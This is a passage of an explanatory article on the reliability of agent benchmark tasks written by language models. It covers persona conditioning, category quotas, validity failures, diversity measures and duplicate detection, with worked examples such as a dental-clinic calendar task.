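# Reliability of agent test tasks written by language models: personas, difficulty tiers and bilingual instructions

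## How a language model writes a test task for an agent

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a browser, a file system or an email program, to complete a task. Developers compare agents by their scores on benchmarks, which are collections of test tasks. The scores are meaningful only if the tasks are sound. Each task has an instruction, a starting environment for the agent to work in, and a checker, which decides whether the agent succeeded. People used to write nearly all tasks by hand, but increasingly another language model (the generator) writes them from a template. The template specifies an imagined user, called a persona, a category of work, a difficulty tier such as easy, medium or hard, and sometimes two languages for the instruction.

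Here is an invented example of a finished task.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Persona | Lin Yue, 41, office manager of a dental clinic in Hangzhou with four dentists. Writes short, polite messages. |
| Category | Calendar and email |
| Difficulty tier | Medium |
| English instruction | Please move this Thursday's staff meeting to next week, in the earliest hour when all four dentists are free, and email them the new time. Don't change any patient appointments. |
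| Chinese instruction | 请把本周四的员工会议改到下周,选四位牙医都有空的最早的一个小时,并用邮件把新时间通知他们。不要改动任何患者预约。 |
| Starting environment | The date is Monday 2 March 2026. The clinic calendar covers this week and next, with 46 entries that all start and end on the hour, and gives the opening hours as 9:00 to 17:00. The contact list has an email address for each dentist. The agent can list and edit calendar entries, search contacts and send email. |
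| Checker | Reports success if the staff meeting now runs from 14:00 to 15:00 on Tuesday 10 March, each dentist has received an email giving that time, and every patient appointment is as it was. |

This task depends on small details. If it left out the opening hours, for example, six o'clock on Monday morning would be a valid answer, but the checker would reject it.

### Filling the template

For the clinic task, a developer's program would paste Lin Yue's description, "calendar and email", "medium" and the two languages into a fixed prompt and send it to the generator. The generator would have to invent everything else: both instructions, the 46 calendar entries, the dentists' addresses and the hour that counts as correct.

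Published templates tend to have only some of these fields. *ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes one with slots for a domain, a service and a difficulty level. Its system makes tasks for OpenClaw and similar open-source assistants, which work with a user's files, mail and calendar. A developer types a request such as "generate 10 email management tasks, medium difficulty", and one model call turns it into a list of services, a difficulty level and the things the agent must do, see or respect. A program then fills the slots, adds the operations the service offers, and prompts the generator for a structured file containing the instruction, the starting data, the tools, the scoring rules and the safety checks.

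One task from this pipeline asks the agent to review an engineering team's to-do list after a two-week sprint and report which items are open, finished or urgent. The generator supplied seven to-do records, six weighted scoring rules and a ban on deleting anything. Some rules check for particular calls in the server's log or particular words in the report. A model judge (a language model that rates the work) decides the remaining 45% of the marks.

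The difficulty slot holds a single word that the printed prompt does not define, so its meaning depends on how the generator interprets it. *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026) has a prompt that defines the tiers, but only loosely: easy "represents simple", medium "represents moderate", and harder tasks need more steps. The same prompt calls for different roles and tones of voice. It also contradicts itself, since it specifies five tasks but later refers to "the 3 tasks you generate".

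Pipelines also differ in what they create first. *EnvScaler* (2026) gives the generator a finished environment with its starting data, asks for a task that the available operations can complete, and uses a separate prompt to produce a checklist for verifying the result. *AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026) starts from the solution. In its worked example, the persona is Marcus Caldwell, a purchasing manager at a parts manufacturer. The generator first plans how to reach an answer: filter the delivery log to Caldwell's Asian metal suppliers, compute how many deliveries arrived on time, and compare the result with the company's standard. The pipeline then builds the tables, mixing in misleading records, and runs the planned calculation on them. The result is 78 of 96 deliveries on time, or 81.25%, against a required 90%. The agent sees a much vaguer request, which mentions that something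 is off with last week's report and asks whether the vendors are "hitting the mark this quarter".

Computing the answer from the finished data helps keep the two consistent. If a generator writes 46 calendar entries and also gives the free hour without checking them, that hour may already be booked.

*WorldBench* (2026) gives each persona a name, role, location and language, and builds its tasks separately in each of seven languages, including Chinese and English, instead of translating one set. Benchmarks in use also contain bilingual pairs of instructions that are meant to set the same task. *Reward Engine* (2026) uses 104 task versions from the Claw-Eval benchmark, but these come from only 68 scenarios and include 36 bilingual pairs, so counting each version as a separate task counts 36 scenarios twice.

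*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is mostly useful here as a contrast to model-written tasks, since people curated its tasks. It puts 300 tasks into one common format, with 2,159 separate scoring items. In each run, the system loads the environment, the agent works, and the grading materials enter the sandbox only after the agent has finished, so it cannot read the answers. An agent facing the clinic task would likewise get one of the two instructions and the tools, and would never see the checker.

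### Two ways for a task to be invalid

A task can look complete and still measure the wrong thing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes task validity from outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent succeeds at the task if and only if it has the ability the task is supposed to test. Outcome validity means that the checker reports success if and only if the agent did the task.

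Their example of failed task validity comes from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and a competent agent should look up the rule and refuse. But an agent that returned nothing also passed those tasks. It scored 38%, higher than an agent built on GPT-4o. The clinic task would have a similar flaw if all four dentists were free at nine on Monday, because an agent could pass by picking the first hour of the week without opening any calendars.

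The example for outcome validity is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. Its checker runs tests on the agent's code, but the tests miss some cases, so wrong code can pass. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work that found this happening on 5.2% of the tasks. A checker can also reject a valid solution. In January 2026, Anthropic described how its model Claude Opus 4.5 was marked as failing a task in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, because it found a loophole in the task's booking policy.

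These faults also occur in tasks that didn't come from a persona template, such as those in τ-bench and SWE-bench Verified, but generated checkers can easily have them too. In the sprint-review task from ClawEnvKit, one rule worth 10% of the marks forbids the word "deleted" in the agent's report. The rule is meant to catch destructive behavior, but an honest agent that writes "no tasks were deleted" would lose the marks. Similarly, a checker for the clinic task that searched the emails for "14:00" would reject "2 pm", as well as 下午两点 from an agent that answered in Chinese.

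### From model-written questions to model-written tasks

Large-scale use of models to write evaluations goes back to 2022, when Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2023) released *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. They produced 154 datasets that test for behaviors such as flattery, political opinions and a stated desire for power.

In their basic method, the researchers asked a model to imagine a person with some trait and list statements that person would agree with, then statements the person would disagree with. This gave 5,000 samples for each answer. A second model estimated how likely each label was to be right, and the researchers kept up to 500 examples per label, choosing those with the highest estimates. Each remaining statement became a yes/no question. Other datasets in the collection used multiple choice, and one set put invented user biographies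 before the questions, which is fairly close to the persona field in today's templates.

Crowdworkers then checked at least 100 examples from each dataset they reviewed. They judged the labels correct 95.7% of the time over 133 evaluations (95.5% in a later passage of the paper). They also noticed that examples on complicated topics were weaker and that variety was limited. Later critics raised further objections.

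The 95.7% should not be applied to agent tasks. A question of this kind consists of a sentence and a label, which a crowdworker can compare in a few seconds. An agent task also needs an environment in which the instruction makes sense and a checker that fits both. Li and colleagues represent the task as a triple, E = (P, M, C), where P is the instruction, M is the tools together with a log of their use, and C is the scoring rules. The generator can write a flawless P and still produce a faulty task. To confirm that Tuesday at 14:00 is the right answer for the clinic, a reviewer would have to read the calendar.

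Later systems gradually added the missing parts. *BENCHAGENTS* (Butt, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to plan the parameters of a calendar problem, such as the number of participants and the length of the meeting, and to write code that sampled values for them. The question and its checks used the same parameters, which makes a mismatch between them less likely. The models under test still only had to answer in text.

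*MCP-Bench* (2025) generated tasks for agents with real tools. Its pipeline finds chains of tools in which one tool's output feeds the next, has a model describe the chain as an instruction, and then rewrites the instruction so it no longer names the tools or the steps.

In *Self-building benchmarks*, del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025) had a single model write entire work exams in six messages: an overview, instructions, materials, a submission format, an answer key and a scoring script. If the answer key scored below 99% under the script, the model had to rewrite both. This check catches disagreements between the key and the script, but it misses a wrong key that the script agrees with. They also excluded any work that needs tools, and only 149 of the 2,058 occupational tasks they considered (about 7%) passed their filters.

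### Why developers generate tasks

The obvious reason to have a language model write the tasks is cost. Li and colleagues generated 1,040 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 18 hours for about $80 in fees, or roughly eight cents per task. They estimate that 104 comparable Claw-Eval tasks took 208 hours of human work, assuming one person spent two hours on each. The fee per task is a safer figure than their claim that the method is 13,800 times cheaper, which on these numbers would mean paying the human author about $530 an hour.

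The cost of a usable task also includes the drafts that are rejected. *Simulate to Generalize* (2026) describes a pipeline that makes tasks for training agents, not for testing them, at about four cents per task. In one run, GLM-4.7 wrote 32,009 tasks, and the same model acting as judge accepted only 10,509 of them. The others were unsolvable, badly formatted or did not match the attributes specified in the template. If the four cents refers to each draft, an accepted task costs about twelve cents, which is still very little, but having a person check it remains expensive.

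Generation also helps with coverage, because a developer can ask for more tasks in a neglected category, or tasks that target a known weakness, without recruiting experts in that field. Noronha and colleagues automate this with a system that adjusts the mix of tasks in the next round based on which kinds the agent fails.

The remaining reason is that benchmarks become less useful over time, either because models improve until they all score near the top or because the tasks leak into training data. In February 2026 OpenAI explained that it had stopped using SWE-bench Verified because of design flaws and contamination. Newly generated tasks avoid contamination for a while. Li and colleagues call their tasks "contamination-free by construction", which is fair when the tasks are first generated, but a published set can leak like any other. The lasting benefit is that a new set can be generated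 cheaply.

### What faulty tasks do to a score

A faulty task is one that an agent cannot complete as stated, or whose checker rejects correct work or accepts incorrect work. Suppose that a benchmark has N tasks and that a share e of them is faulty. The agent then faces (1 − e) × N sound tasks and e × N faulty ones. Adding up its successes in both groups and dividing by N gives

observed score = (1 − e) × score on sound tasks + e × score on faulty tasks.

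If 10% of a benchmark's tasks are faulty and always end in failure, an agent that succeeds on 80% of valid tasks will score 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 0% = 72%. A perfect agent would score 90%, and someone reading the leaderboard might conclude that the remaining 10% of tasks are very hard when they are actually impossible.

If the faulty tasks always end in success instead, the same agent scores 82%. So we cannot tell from the share of faulty tasks alone how far off a score is, or in which direction. An observed 72% with e = 10% fits any true score from about 69% (every faulty task passed) to 80% (every one failed). The τ-bench result is an extreme case because an agent that does nothing has no real successes, so its entire 38% came from tasks that should not have counted.

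In practice, e can be well above 10%. OpenAI estimated in 2026 that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, another programming benchmark, are broken. If an agent failed all the broken tasks and solved 80% of the rest, it would score 56%.

OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs, and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. Those roughly 82 faulty problems put e at 16% or more for the full benchmark of 500. The audit probably also missed tasks that are too easy to pass, because it covered only problems the model had trouble with. Neither programming benchmark came from a persona template, and neither figure estimates e for generated tasks.

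## Conditioning on a persona and a category

A benchmark of sound tasks can still test very little if the tasks are too similar. A language model given the same prompt a thousand times tends to return the same few ideas. The persona and category fields are mainly there to prevent this repetition.

Persona conditioning means including a persona in the generator's prompt so that the generator writes a task that person might want done. The generator draws a task t from a distribution G(t | x, p, c), where x is the fixed text of the template, p is the persona and c is the category. Changing p and c changes the distribution, and developers hope the resulting tasks will vary more than repeated draws from G(t | x).

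### Other uses of personas

Researchers also use personas later, during the test itself, and findings about those uses don't automatically apply to task writing.

In some benchmarks, a second model plays the user who talks to the agent. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes a way to vary these simulated users' patience, tone of voice and willingness to volunteer information. The environment, goal and success criteria stay the same, so the agent meets more kinds of users but no new tasks. In *PersonaLens*, Zhao, Vania and colleagues (2025) produced 122,133 scenarios from only 111 tasks by combining 1,500 user profiles with the tasks that suited each one.

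Other researchers give the persona to the agent under test. *AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this to test whether an agent acts in character, for example by ordering plant-based food when its persona is vegan. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared answers with and without a persona and found that the persona lowered strict instruction-following by 17 to 30 points in all eight models tested, although the expert content became deeper. A program that accidentally passed Lin Yue's description to the agent could therefore lower the agent's score for reasons unrelated to the clinic's calendar.

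Personas can also be part of the environment. *SentinelBench* (2026) fills its ten mock applications with the profiles of 100 invented people, because an email program, for example, needs contacts to be a good test.

### Persona Hub

Persona Hub is the best-known source of personas for generators. In *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*, Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024) built it from web text by showing a language model a passage and asking who was likely to read, write, like or dislike it. For example, a guideline on giving injections to children produced the persona of a pediatric nurse.

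This method misses people who leave few traces online, such as young children. The researchers also asked the model who was closely connected to each persona, and repeated this for six rounds. For the nurse, it named a chronically ill child, a colleague and a medical supplier's representative. The researchers then removed near-copies by comparing both shared words and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text), with a similarity threshold of 0.9 for each. This left 1,015,863,523 personas. They first released 200,000 of them, then 370 million expert personas in February 2025.

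A developer uses a persona by inserting it into a request, such as one for a math problem. For user instructions, the closest thing in the collection to agent tasks, the prompt has the model guess what the persona might ask an assistant to do.

Ge and colleagues concluded that the personas can ensure diversity "even at a billion scale". In their main test, they used 100 pairs of personas at each of three similarity levels (0.4, 0.6 and 0.8). A model wrote one math problem per persona, with random sampling turned off, and they measured how similar the two problems in each pair were. More similar personas led to more similar problems, but the problems tended to be less alike than the personas. Even when the personas had a similarity of 0.9, most pairs of problems had a similarity between 0.6 and 0.75.

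This is decent evidence that a persona changes what the model writes. It is much weaker evidence for the billion-scale claim, because a billion problems form about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs, so even a tiny fraction of near-copies would mean a huge number of duplicates. It's also unclear what "less similar" means when comparing problems with personas, since embedding similarities for math problems and for one-line descriptions needn't be on the same scale.

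In the same experiment, the problems became more similar when the prompt also required them to be about finance and probability. This result matters more for agent tasks than the previous one because a template with a category field always restricts the subject in this way. A persona therefore probably has less influence in such a template than in the unrestricted test.

### DeepResearchEval, step by step

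*DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used personas to write tasks for agents that search the web and produce long reports. GPT-5-mini did all of the writing and filtering.

The model began with ten domains, such as health, politics and transportation, and generated five personas for each. Every persona had a name, a role, an affiliation, a subdomain and a background of 100 to 150 words. The model then wrote four research questions for each of the 50 personas, which gave 200 candidates. The prompt required each question to be 10 to 50 words long and to need at least two rounds of searching and several kinds of source. It also required explicit time limits in 70% of the questions.

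The candidate questions then went through two filters. In the qualification filter, the model judged whether a question needed recent information, several sources and investigation from several angles, and whether it suited the persona's background. Only questions with a confidence score above 0.7 went on. In the search-necessity filter, the model tried to answer each remaining question from memory, and a separate call graded the answer for accuracy, depth, timeliness and other qualities. Questions with good answers were dropped, since an agent wouldn't need to search to answer them. The two filters removed 45 candidates and kept 155. The search-necessity filter depends on what GPT-5-mini knows, so a developer who tests newer models would have to run it again.

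Seven experts with PhDs then independently reviewed the 155 questions.

| Experts who approved | 0–1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of questions | 0% | 4% | 15% | 15% | 26% | 30% | 9% |

Most of the questions (80%) got approval from at least four of the seven experts, but only 9% got it from all seven. The average was about 4.9 approvals. Wang and colleagues released the 100 questions that the experts ranked best, so the published set is presumably better than these figures suggest.

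The experts checked whether each question needed several rounds of searching, evidence from several sources and substantial analysis. The prompt already required these things, so the audit mainly shows that GPT-5-mini followed its instructions fairly well.

The audit did not test whether the questions differ from one another. The experts rated each question separately, so they could have approved two that were almost the same. This could easily happen because the prompt encourages "hot" topics and suggests stablecoin regulation, AI safety debates and semiconductor export bans. An economist and a software developer might both get a question about stablecoins.

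No one compared the questions with ones real users had asked, either. An expert can agree that a question takes a lot of research and still doubt that anybody would ask it. Wang and colleagues also had no comparison set written without personas, so we can't tell from the 80% what the personas contributed.

### Varied personas, therefore varied tasks?

The reasoning behind DeepResearchEval, and behind AgentSynth, a pipeline for computer-use tasks that also starts from personas, goes roughly like this:

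1. The personas differ from one another.
2. The generator's output depends on the persona, so different personas lead to different text.
3. These differences affect what the agent has to do, and not just the names and the setting.
4. Therefore, the tasks test different things.

The conclusion follows if all three premises hold, but they have quite different amounts of support.

Developers can't assume that the personas differ. When Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Generators*, simply asked a model for diverse personas, the results clustered around stereotypes. Picking personas at random from a large collection can also leave some more alike than necessary. Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Homogeneity*, found that the distance between the two closest personas was 13.67 in a random set and 20.98 in a set chosen from the same pool to be as spread out as possible.

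The evidence is strongest for the persona's effect on a model's output. In *Personas with Attitudes*, Fröhling, Demartini and Assenmacher (2024) had two small models label 571 social media posts as toxic or not, 1,000 times with different Persona Hub personas and 1,000 times without any. The models' agreement with human majority labels varied much more with personas than without. A given persona also had much the same effect when repeated, so the variation wasn't just noise. Newer models can act on quite subtle traits. The best one in Huang and colleagues' tests behaved in character on 84.7% of tasks, although the tasks never mentioned the trait in question.

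It is much less certain whether the differences affect the agent's work. In an example from Ge and colleagues, the model was asked to write a geometry problem using the persona of a linguist interested in social interaction. It wrote about a Dr. Elena, who seats eight people evenly around a circular table ten feet across to discuss sociolinguistics and wants to know how far apart they are along the edge. The answer is 10π/8, or about 3.9 feet, whatever Dr. Elena's profession.

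Agent tasks can have the same problem. If Lin Yue managed a law firm with four partners, the agent would still have to find the earliest hour when four people are free and email them. But a persona can change the work itself. A freelance translator who bills clients in three currencies might need the agent to look up exchange rates, which no version of the clinic task would require.

### Comparing persona-derived and human-written prompts

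The most direct challenge to the diversity claim is *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting* (Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan, 2025). It compares two sets of instructions written by people, Dolly and No Robots, with two sets that models wrote from Persona Hub personas. One of the model-written sets is Persona Hub's own, and the other is a later set from the Tülu 3 project.

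They used five measures of variety. The compression ratio is the size of the text divided by its size after compression. Repetitive text compresses well, so its ratio is higher. The second measure is the same ratio calculated on grammatical categories, such as noun and verb, instead of words. N-gram diversity measures how many of the word sequences are distinct. Self-repetition measures how often long phrases recur across different texts, and homogenization estimates how close the texts are in meaning. N-gram diversity is the only measure where a higher number means more variety.

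| Instructions | Compression ratio | Grammar compression | N-gram diversity | Self-repetition | Homogenization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly (people) | 2.58 | 5.84 | 2.33 | 2.95 | 0.55 |
| No Robots (people) | 2.47 | 5.13 | 2.44 | 4.10 | 0.54 |
| Persona Hub (model) | 2.84 | 6.21 | 2.00 | 5.73 | 0.60 |
| Tülu 3 (model) | 3.20 | 6.30 | 1.51 | 6.96 | 0.59 |

Both persona-derived sets are less diverse than both human sets on all five measures. So personas clearly don't guarantee the variety that people produce.

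However, the comparison has no model-written set without personas, so the personas may have helped a lot even though the model still trailed the human writers. Four of the five measures concern wording or grammar and could miss the difference between two tasks that sound alike but need different tools. The instructions are also for chatbots and have no environment or checker.

In another experiment, on responses rather than tasks, Kambhatla and colleagues did include a condition without personas. Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3 answered 100 creative-writing prompts with no persona, with detailed personas, and with shortened ones. For example, "a PR manager with insights into public relations strategy and press releases for influencers" became "a PR manager". DeepSeek's compression ratio, where lower is better, was 2.36 without a persona, 2.27 with detailed personas and 2.30 with short ones.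 Llama's fell from 2.77 to 2.71 with either kind. Personas didn't reduce homogenization for either model. Giving Llama a word limit and no persona lowered its compression ratio to 2.57, a larger drop than personas produced in either model.

Coarse personas thus did about as well as detailed ones, at least for answers to a fixed prompt. Detail might matter more in task writing, because the generator has to invent the request itself, and a detail such as "four dentists" can suggest data and constraints that "an office manager" would not. But Kambhatla and colleagues found that answers under detailed and short personas became more alike as prompts got longer (a rank correlation of 0.36), and prompts for agent tasks are usually long because they have to describe tools, data formats and scoring rules.

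*More Is Not More* (2026) reports a similar result for opinions. Across seven models, most of the gain in diversity came from having any persona at all. Adding detail to the personas sometimes reduced diversity, and adding more personas widened the range of opinions more effectively. Many short personas therefore seem a better default than a few long biographies, until someone runs the same comparison on agent tasks.

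### Better personas

One could argue that the personas behind these results were poor and that better ones would work. Researchers have tried to improve personas in two main ways.

Personas can be based on population statistics. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Personas collection, for example, uses US demographic data. Paglieri and colleagues used a version with 100,000 personas, and the US edition had a million by August 2026, according to *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* (2026). *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) explains how a similar system works. A program draws an age, gender, education, occupation, region and income from census data, so that each combination is as common as it is in reality. A language model then fills in the rest of the person's life.

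Census data corrects the proportions if a generator produces too many software engineers and too few warehouse workers. But a census doesn't record what people want from an AI agent, so the model still has to make that up. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) objects more broadly that real-world data about people is scattered over separate datasets, and nobody can reassemble it into complete individuals. The US population also differs from the population that uses agents.

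Other projects start from text that real people wrote. *Synthia* (2025) builds personas from social media posts. *DeepPersona* takes its list of personal attributes from thousands of real conversations with ChatGPT, which are closer than social media posts to what a task writer needs.

Paglieri and colleagues instead optimized for a wide spread of personas by evolving the code of a program that writes them. The program first places each persona on a few relevant scales, such as budget and diet for customers of a food delivery app, and then expands each position into a full description. A model role-plays 25 of these personas as they answer a questionnaire, and an evolutionary search keeps the versions of the code whose personas give the widest range of answers. After 500 rounds, the researchers compared the personas with 1,000 real people who had taken a personality test. The evolved personas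 covered 62.9% of the range of human answers, and Nemotron-Personas covered 51.5%. A separate sample of real people covered 91.1%.

They also ran a test somewhat closer to task writing. Personas reacted to an imaginary relocation assistant's default plan for people moving to London, and the researchers counted how many of the plan's known problems the personas raised. Evolved personas raised 78.9%, Nemotron-Personas 53.5%, and personas with only a name 46.9%. Nemotron-Personas, which are based on American census data, thus scored about seven points higher than bare names in a British scenario. The gap was far larger on a food delivery app, where Nemotron-Personas scored 70.5% and bare names 15.7%. A simpler method, in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote the persona program once, reached 73.7% in London and 73.8% on the food app, so a developer could get most of the benefit without an evolutionary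 search.

These results show that the choice of personas affects questionnaire answers and reactions to products, but they don't cover agent tasks. Moon and colleagues also got more varied responses from spread-out personas than from random ones, but they say they don't assume that greater distance between personas means greater distance between outputs. A similar comparison for agent tasks would have the same generator write three sets of tasks, one with random personas, one with optimized personas and one with none.

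### Stereotyped tasks

Personas can also make tasks narrower. Kambhatla and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which models that took on a persona flattened or caricatured the persona's group. In a benchmark, this might mean nurses who only ask about shift schedules and pensioners who only ask how to enlarge the text on their phones.

Persona Hub is prone to this because it infers each person from a single passage of text, or from a relationship to such a person, so most of them have one dominant interest. In the sample requests that Ge and colleagues present, a moving company driver asks how to move a grand piano, a chemist asks for an experiment on reaction rates, and a musician asks about audio filters. Real drivers also fill in tax forms and plan children's birthdays. Because a persona like this is in effect a single topic, it can help widen the range of topics in a benchmark,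 but it provides little information about what drivers or musicians need.

DeepResearchEval may strengthen the effect, since its qualification filter favors questions that match the persona's expertise and might reject a football coach's question about mortgage rates. Its prompt also calls for advanced questions from experts and practical ones from everyone else, which ties the persona to the difficulty of the task. If an agent did worse on professors' questions than on hobbyists', the reason might only be that the generator wrote harder questions for professors.

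Personality can be stereotyped as well. In one of Paglieri and colleagues' scenarios, the personas had been in a car crash with a distracted driver. Personas generated by the simpler methods stayed polite and cooperative even when their car was badly damaged. A task generator with the same tendency would write courteous, complete instructions for every persona.

### Can the agent ignore the persona?

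Huang and colleagues apply a useful test before they admit a task to AgentPersonaBench. They ask whether an agent could pass the task without conditioning on the persona. In one of their tasks, an agent with a vegan persona answers three survey questions, each offering two plant-based dishes and two with meat. An agent that picks at random has a (1/2)³ = 12.5% chance of passing.

An automated audit searches for the trait's name in everything the agent can see, and tries blind strategies such as always taking the first option. Human reviewers then look for subtler hints and for wrong answers that nobody would choose. They sent back 1,957 of 3,882 candidate tasks at least once, which suggests that shortcuts and other flaws are common in first drafts.

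AgentPersonaBench gives the agent the persona, so a good task there is one the agent can't pass if it ignores the persona. But in an ordinary task written from a persona template, the agent sees only the instruction and the environment, so it must be able to pass without knowing the persona. For example, the persona Lin Yue writes short, polite messages. If the checker required the agent's emails to be short for that reason, a competent agent could fail without doing anything wrong.

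Developers can find out what a persona contributes to a task by generating the task again with another persona, or none, while keeping the rest of the template the same. They can then compare the tools, constraints and answers. If only the names and the workplace change, 50 personas have produced 50 versions of one task, which may all be valid but are not 50 separate tests of an agent.

### What category quotas fix

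Categories are easier to control, because a program can set them before the generator writes anything. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool that lets the developer specify how often each value of a field should occur. The program draws a value and inserts it into the prompt. If the developer sets calendar tasks to 20%, about 20% of the prompts will call for them, regardless of what the model would otherwise write about.

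This prevents lopsided benchmarks such as AgentPersonaBench, which has 1,404 tasks about people's interests and six about their professional lives. Interests make up 57% of the benchmark, and a single professional task can change its category's score by almost 17 points.

Quotas also determine how much each category counts toward the overall score. If w is the share of tasks in a category and s is the agent's score on them, the overall score is the sum of w × s over all categories. An agent that succeeds on 90% of email tasks and 50% of spreadsheet tasks scores 70% if the benchmark has equal numbers of each, but 82% if four-fifths of the tasks are about email. A quota makes this choice visible, but the developer can't determine from it which shares reflect real use.

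A quota also doesn't ensure variety within a category. Twenty calendar tasks can all be about moving a meeting, and Ge and colleagues' finance and probability test suggests that restricting the subject tends to make the outputs more alike. Categories can also overlap. Two of the ten domains in DeepResearchEval's persona prompt, "software development" and "science and technology", may partly do so, because the sample subdomains for both are about artificial intelligence.

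A program that draws personas and categories independently will sometimes produce mismatches, such as a request for a corporate tax task from a seven-year-old. DeepResearchEval avoids this by inventing personas to fit the domain, but the persona then adds less information beyond the domain itself. Zhao and colleagues instead had a model mark the domains each user wouldn't care about and left those out, which removed about 27% of the 166,500 possible combinations of users and tasks.

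Filtering can also upset the balance between categories. DeepResearchEval started with exactly 20 candidates in each domain, but its filtering criteria did not depend on domain, and the experts' rankings decided the final 100. To keep its quotas, a pipeline has to recount the tasks at the end and generate replacements for any category that has fallen short.

Even then, the scores for single categories may be too noisy to use. With 100 tasks in ten equal categories, each category score for an agent whose true success rate is 80% has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10), or about 13 percentage points. Two equally good agents could easily differ by 20 points by chance on health questions.

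## When two generated tasks are duplicates

Personas and category quotas spread tasks over more settings and subjects, but they don't prevent repeats. The same two tasks can count as duplicates or not, depending on whether a developer compares their wording, their meaning, the actions they require, or which models succeed at them.

Here are two invented requests with different personas and different wording:

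- A school librarian writes, "The Year 7 reading group can't come on Friday. Please take their booking off the library calendar and let Ms. Okafor know by email."
- The secretary of a sailing club writes, "Too much wind for Saturday's race briefing. Clear it from the clubhouse diary and email the skipper."

In both cases the agent finds a calendar entry, deletes it, looks up an address and sends an email. The next two requests differ by one letter:

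- "Refund Ms. Adeyemi's last order and email her a confirmation."
- "Refund Ms. Adeyemi's lost order and email her a confirmation."

To refund a customer's last order, the agent lists her orders and refunds the most recent one. To refund her lost order, it also has to check the delivery records to find the parcel that never arrived.

| Are they duplicates in this sense? | Library and sailing club | Last order and lost order |
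|---|---|---|
| Same wording | No | Nearly |
| Same meaning | Partly | Nearly |
| Same sequence of actions | Yes | No |
| Same successes and failures across models | Probably | Only a test can tell |

### Overlapping words

The check that needs the least computation counts the distinct n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that two texts share. Their overlap is this count divided by the number of distinct n-grams that occur in either text.

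Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *AgentAtlas*, used this check on items that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote. Each item describes a situation or a record of an agent's actions, and the tested model chooses a label for it, such as "ask" or "refuse". They removed any item whose 5-gram overlap with an earlier item in the same part of the collection was above 0.7, which left 1,342 items.

The two refund requests have ten words each, and so six 5-grams each. Four of the six contain the changed word, so the requests share two of ten distinct 5-grams, an overlap of 0.2. The filter would correctly keep both requests, but it would also keep both if the change made no difference to the task, for example if "latest" replaced "last".

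Longer texts have the opposite problem. If a text has N different 5-grams and one word in the middle changes, the overlap between the two versions is (N − 5) / (N + 5). This exceeds 0.7 when the text has 33 or more words, so if two long tasks were identical except that one had "last" where the other had "lost", the filter would delete one of them.

Comparing only the instructions also misses differences between environments. In one of Mazaheri and Mazaheri's examples, a user says "reschedule the meeting" when two meetings match, and the agent should ask which one. If only one meeting matched, the agent should reschedule it without asking. A developer could add the environment to the text before comparing, but in the clinic task the 46 calendar entries would then affect the result more than the instruction would.

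Comparing every pair is slow in large collections. A faster method, MinHash, estimates the overlap from short fingerprints of the texts, but it has the same limitations as measuring the overlap directly. In *InfoSynth*, Garg, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied it with a cut-off of 0.75 to Python problems written by GPT-4o.

### Close meanings

A filter can use embeddings to detect paraphrases that share few words. It usually compares two embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

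*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) used such a filter on multiple-choice questions based on textbooks. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the questions and Claude Opus 4.6 checked them. The program then joined each question to its correct answer, calculated an embedding, and discarded any question whose similarity to one already kept was above 0.90.

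| Subject | Questions that passed the checks | Removed as duplicates | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal finance | 213 | 14 | 6.6% |
| Corporate finance | 790 | 104 | 13.2% |
| Machine learning | 1,003 | 33 | 3.3% |

Reviewers then read every remaining question from a random 10% of the chapters and found no duplicates within a chapter. But the filter worked chapter by chapter, and the machine learning questions came from three textbooks on overlapping material, so two very similar questions from different books could both have passed the filter.

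The order of comparison also affects how many questions are kept. Suppose question B is close to both A and C, but A and C are not close to each other. If the program starts with A, it removes B and keeps two questions, but if it starts with B, it removes A and C and keeps only one.

Adding the correct answer to the text helps because it can separate questions that read alike. For an agent task, the equivalent would be the reference solution. Without it, an embedding filter would probably treat the two refund requests as near-copies and the library and sailing club requests as different, which is the opposite of what an agent test needs.

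### The Vendi score

A filter makes decisions about pairs, but developers also want to know how varied a whole benchmark is. *The Vendi Score* (2022) adapts a measure from ecology for this purpose. It starts with a table K that gives the similarity of every item to every other item, with 1 for identical items. After dividing K by the number of items n, one calculates the eigenvalues λ of the result. These are n numbers that add up to 1 and describe how the set divides into independent directions. The score is

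Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ),

where the sum runs over all the eigenvalues and a zero eigenvalue adds nothing. The result works as an effective number of different items.

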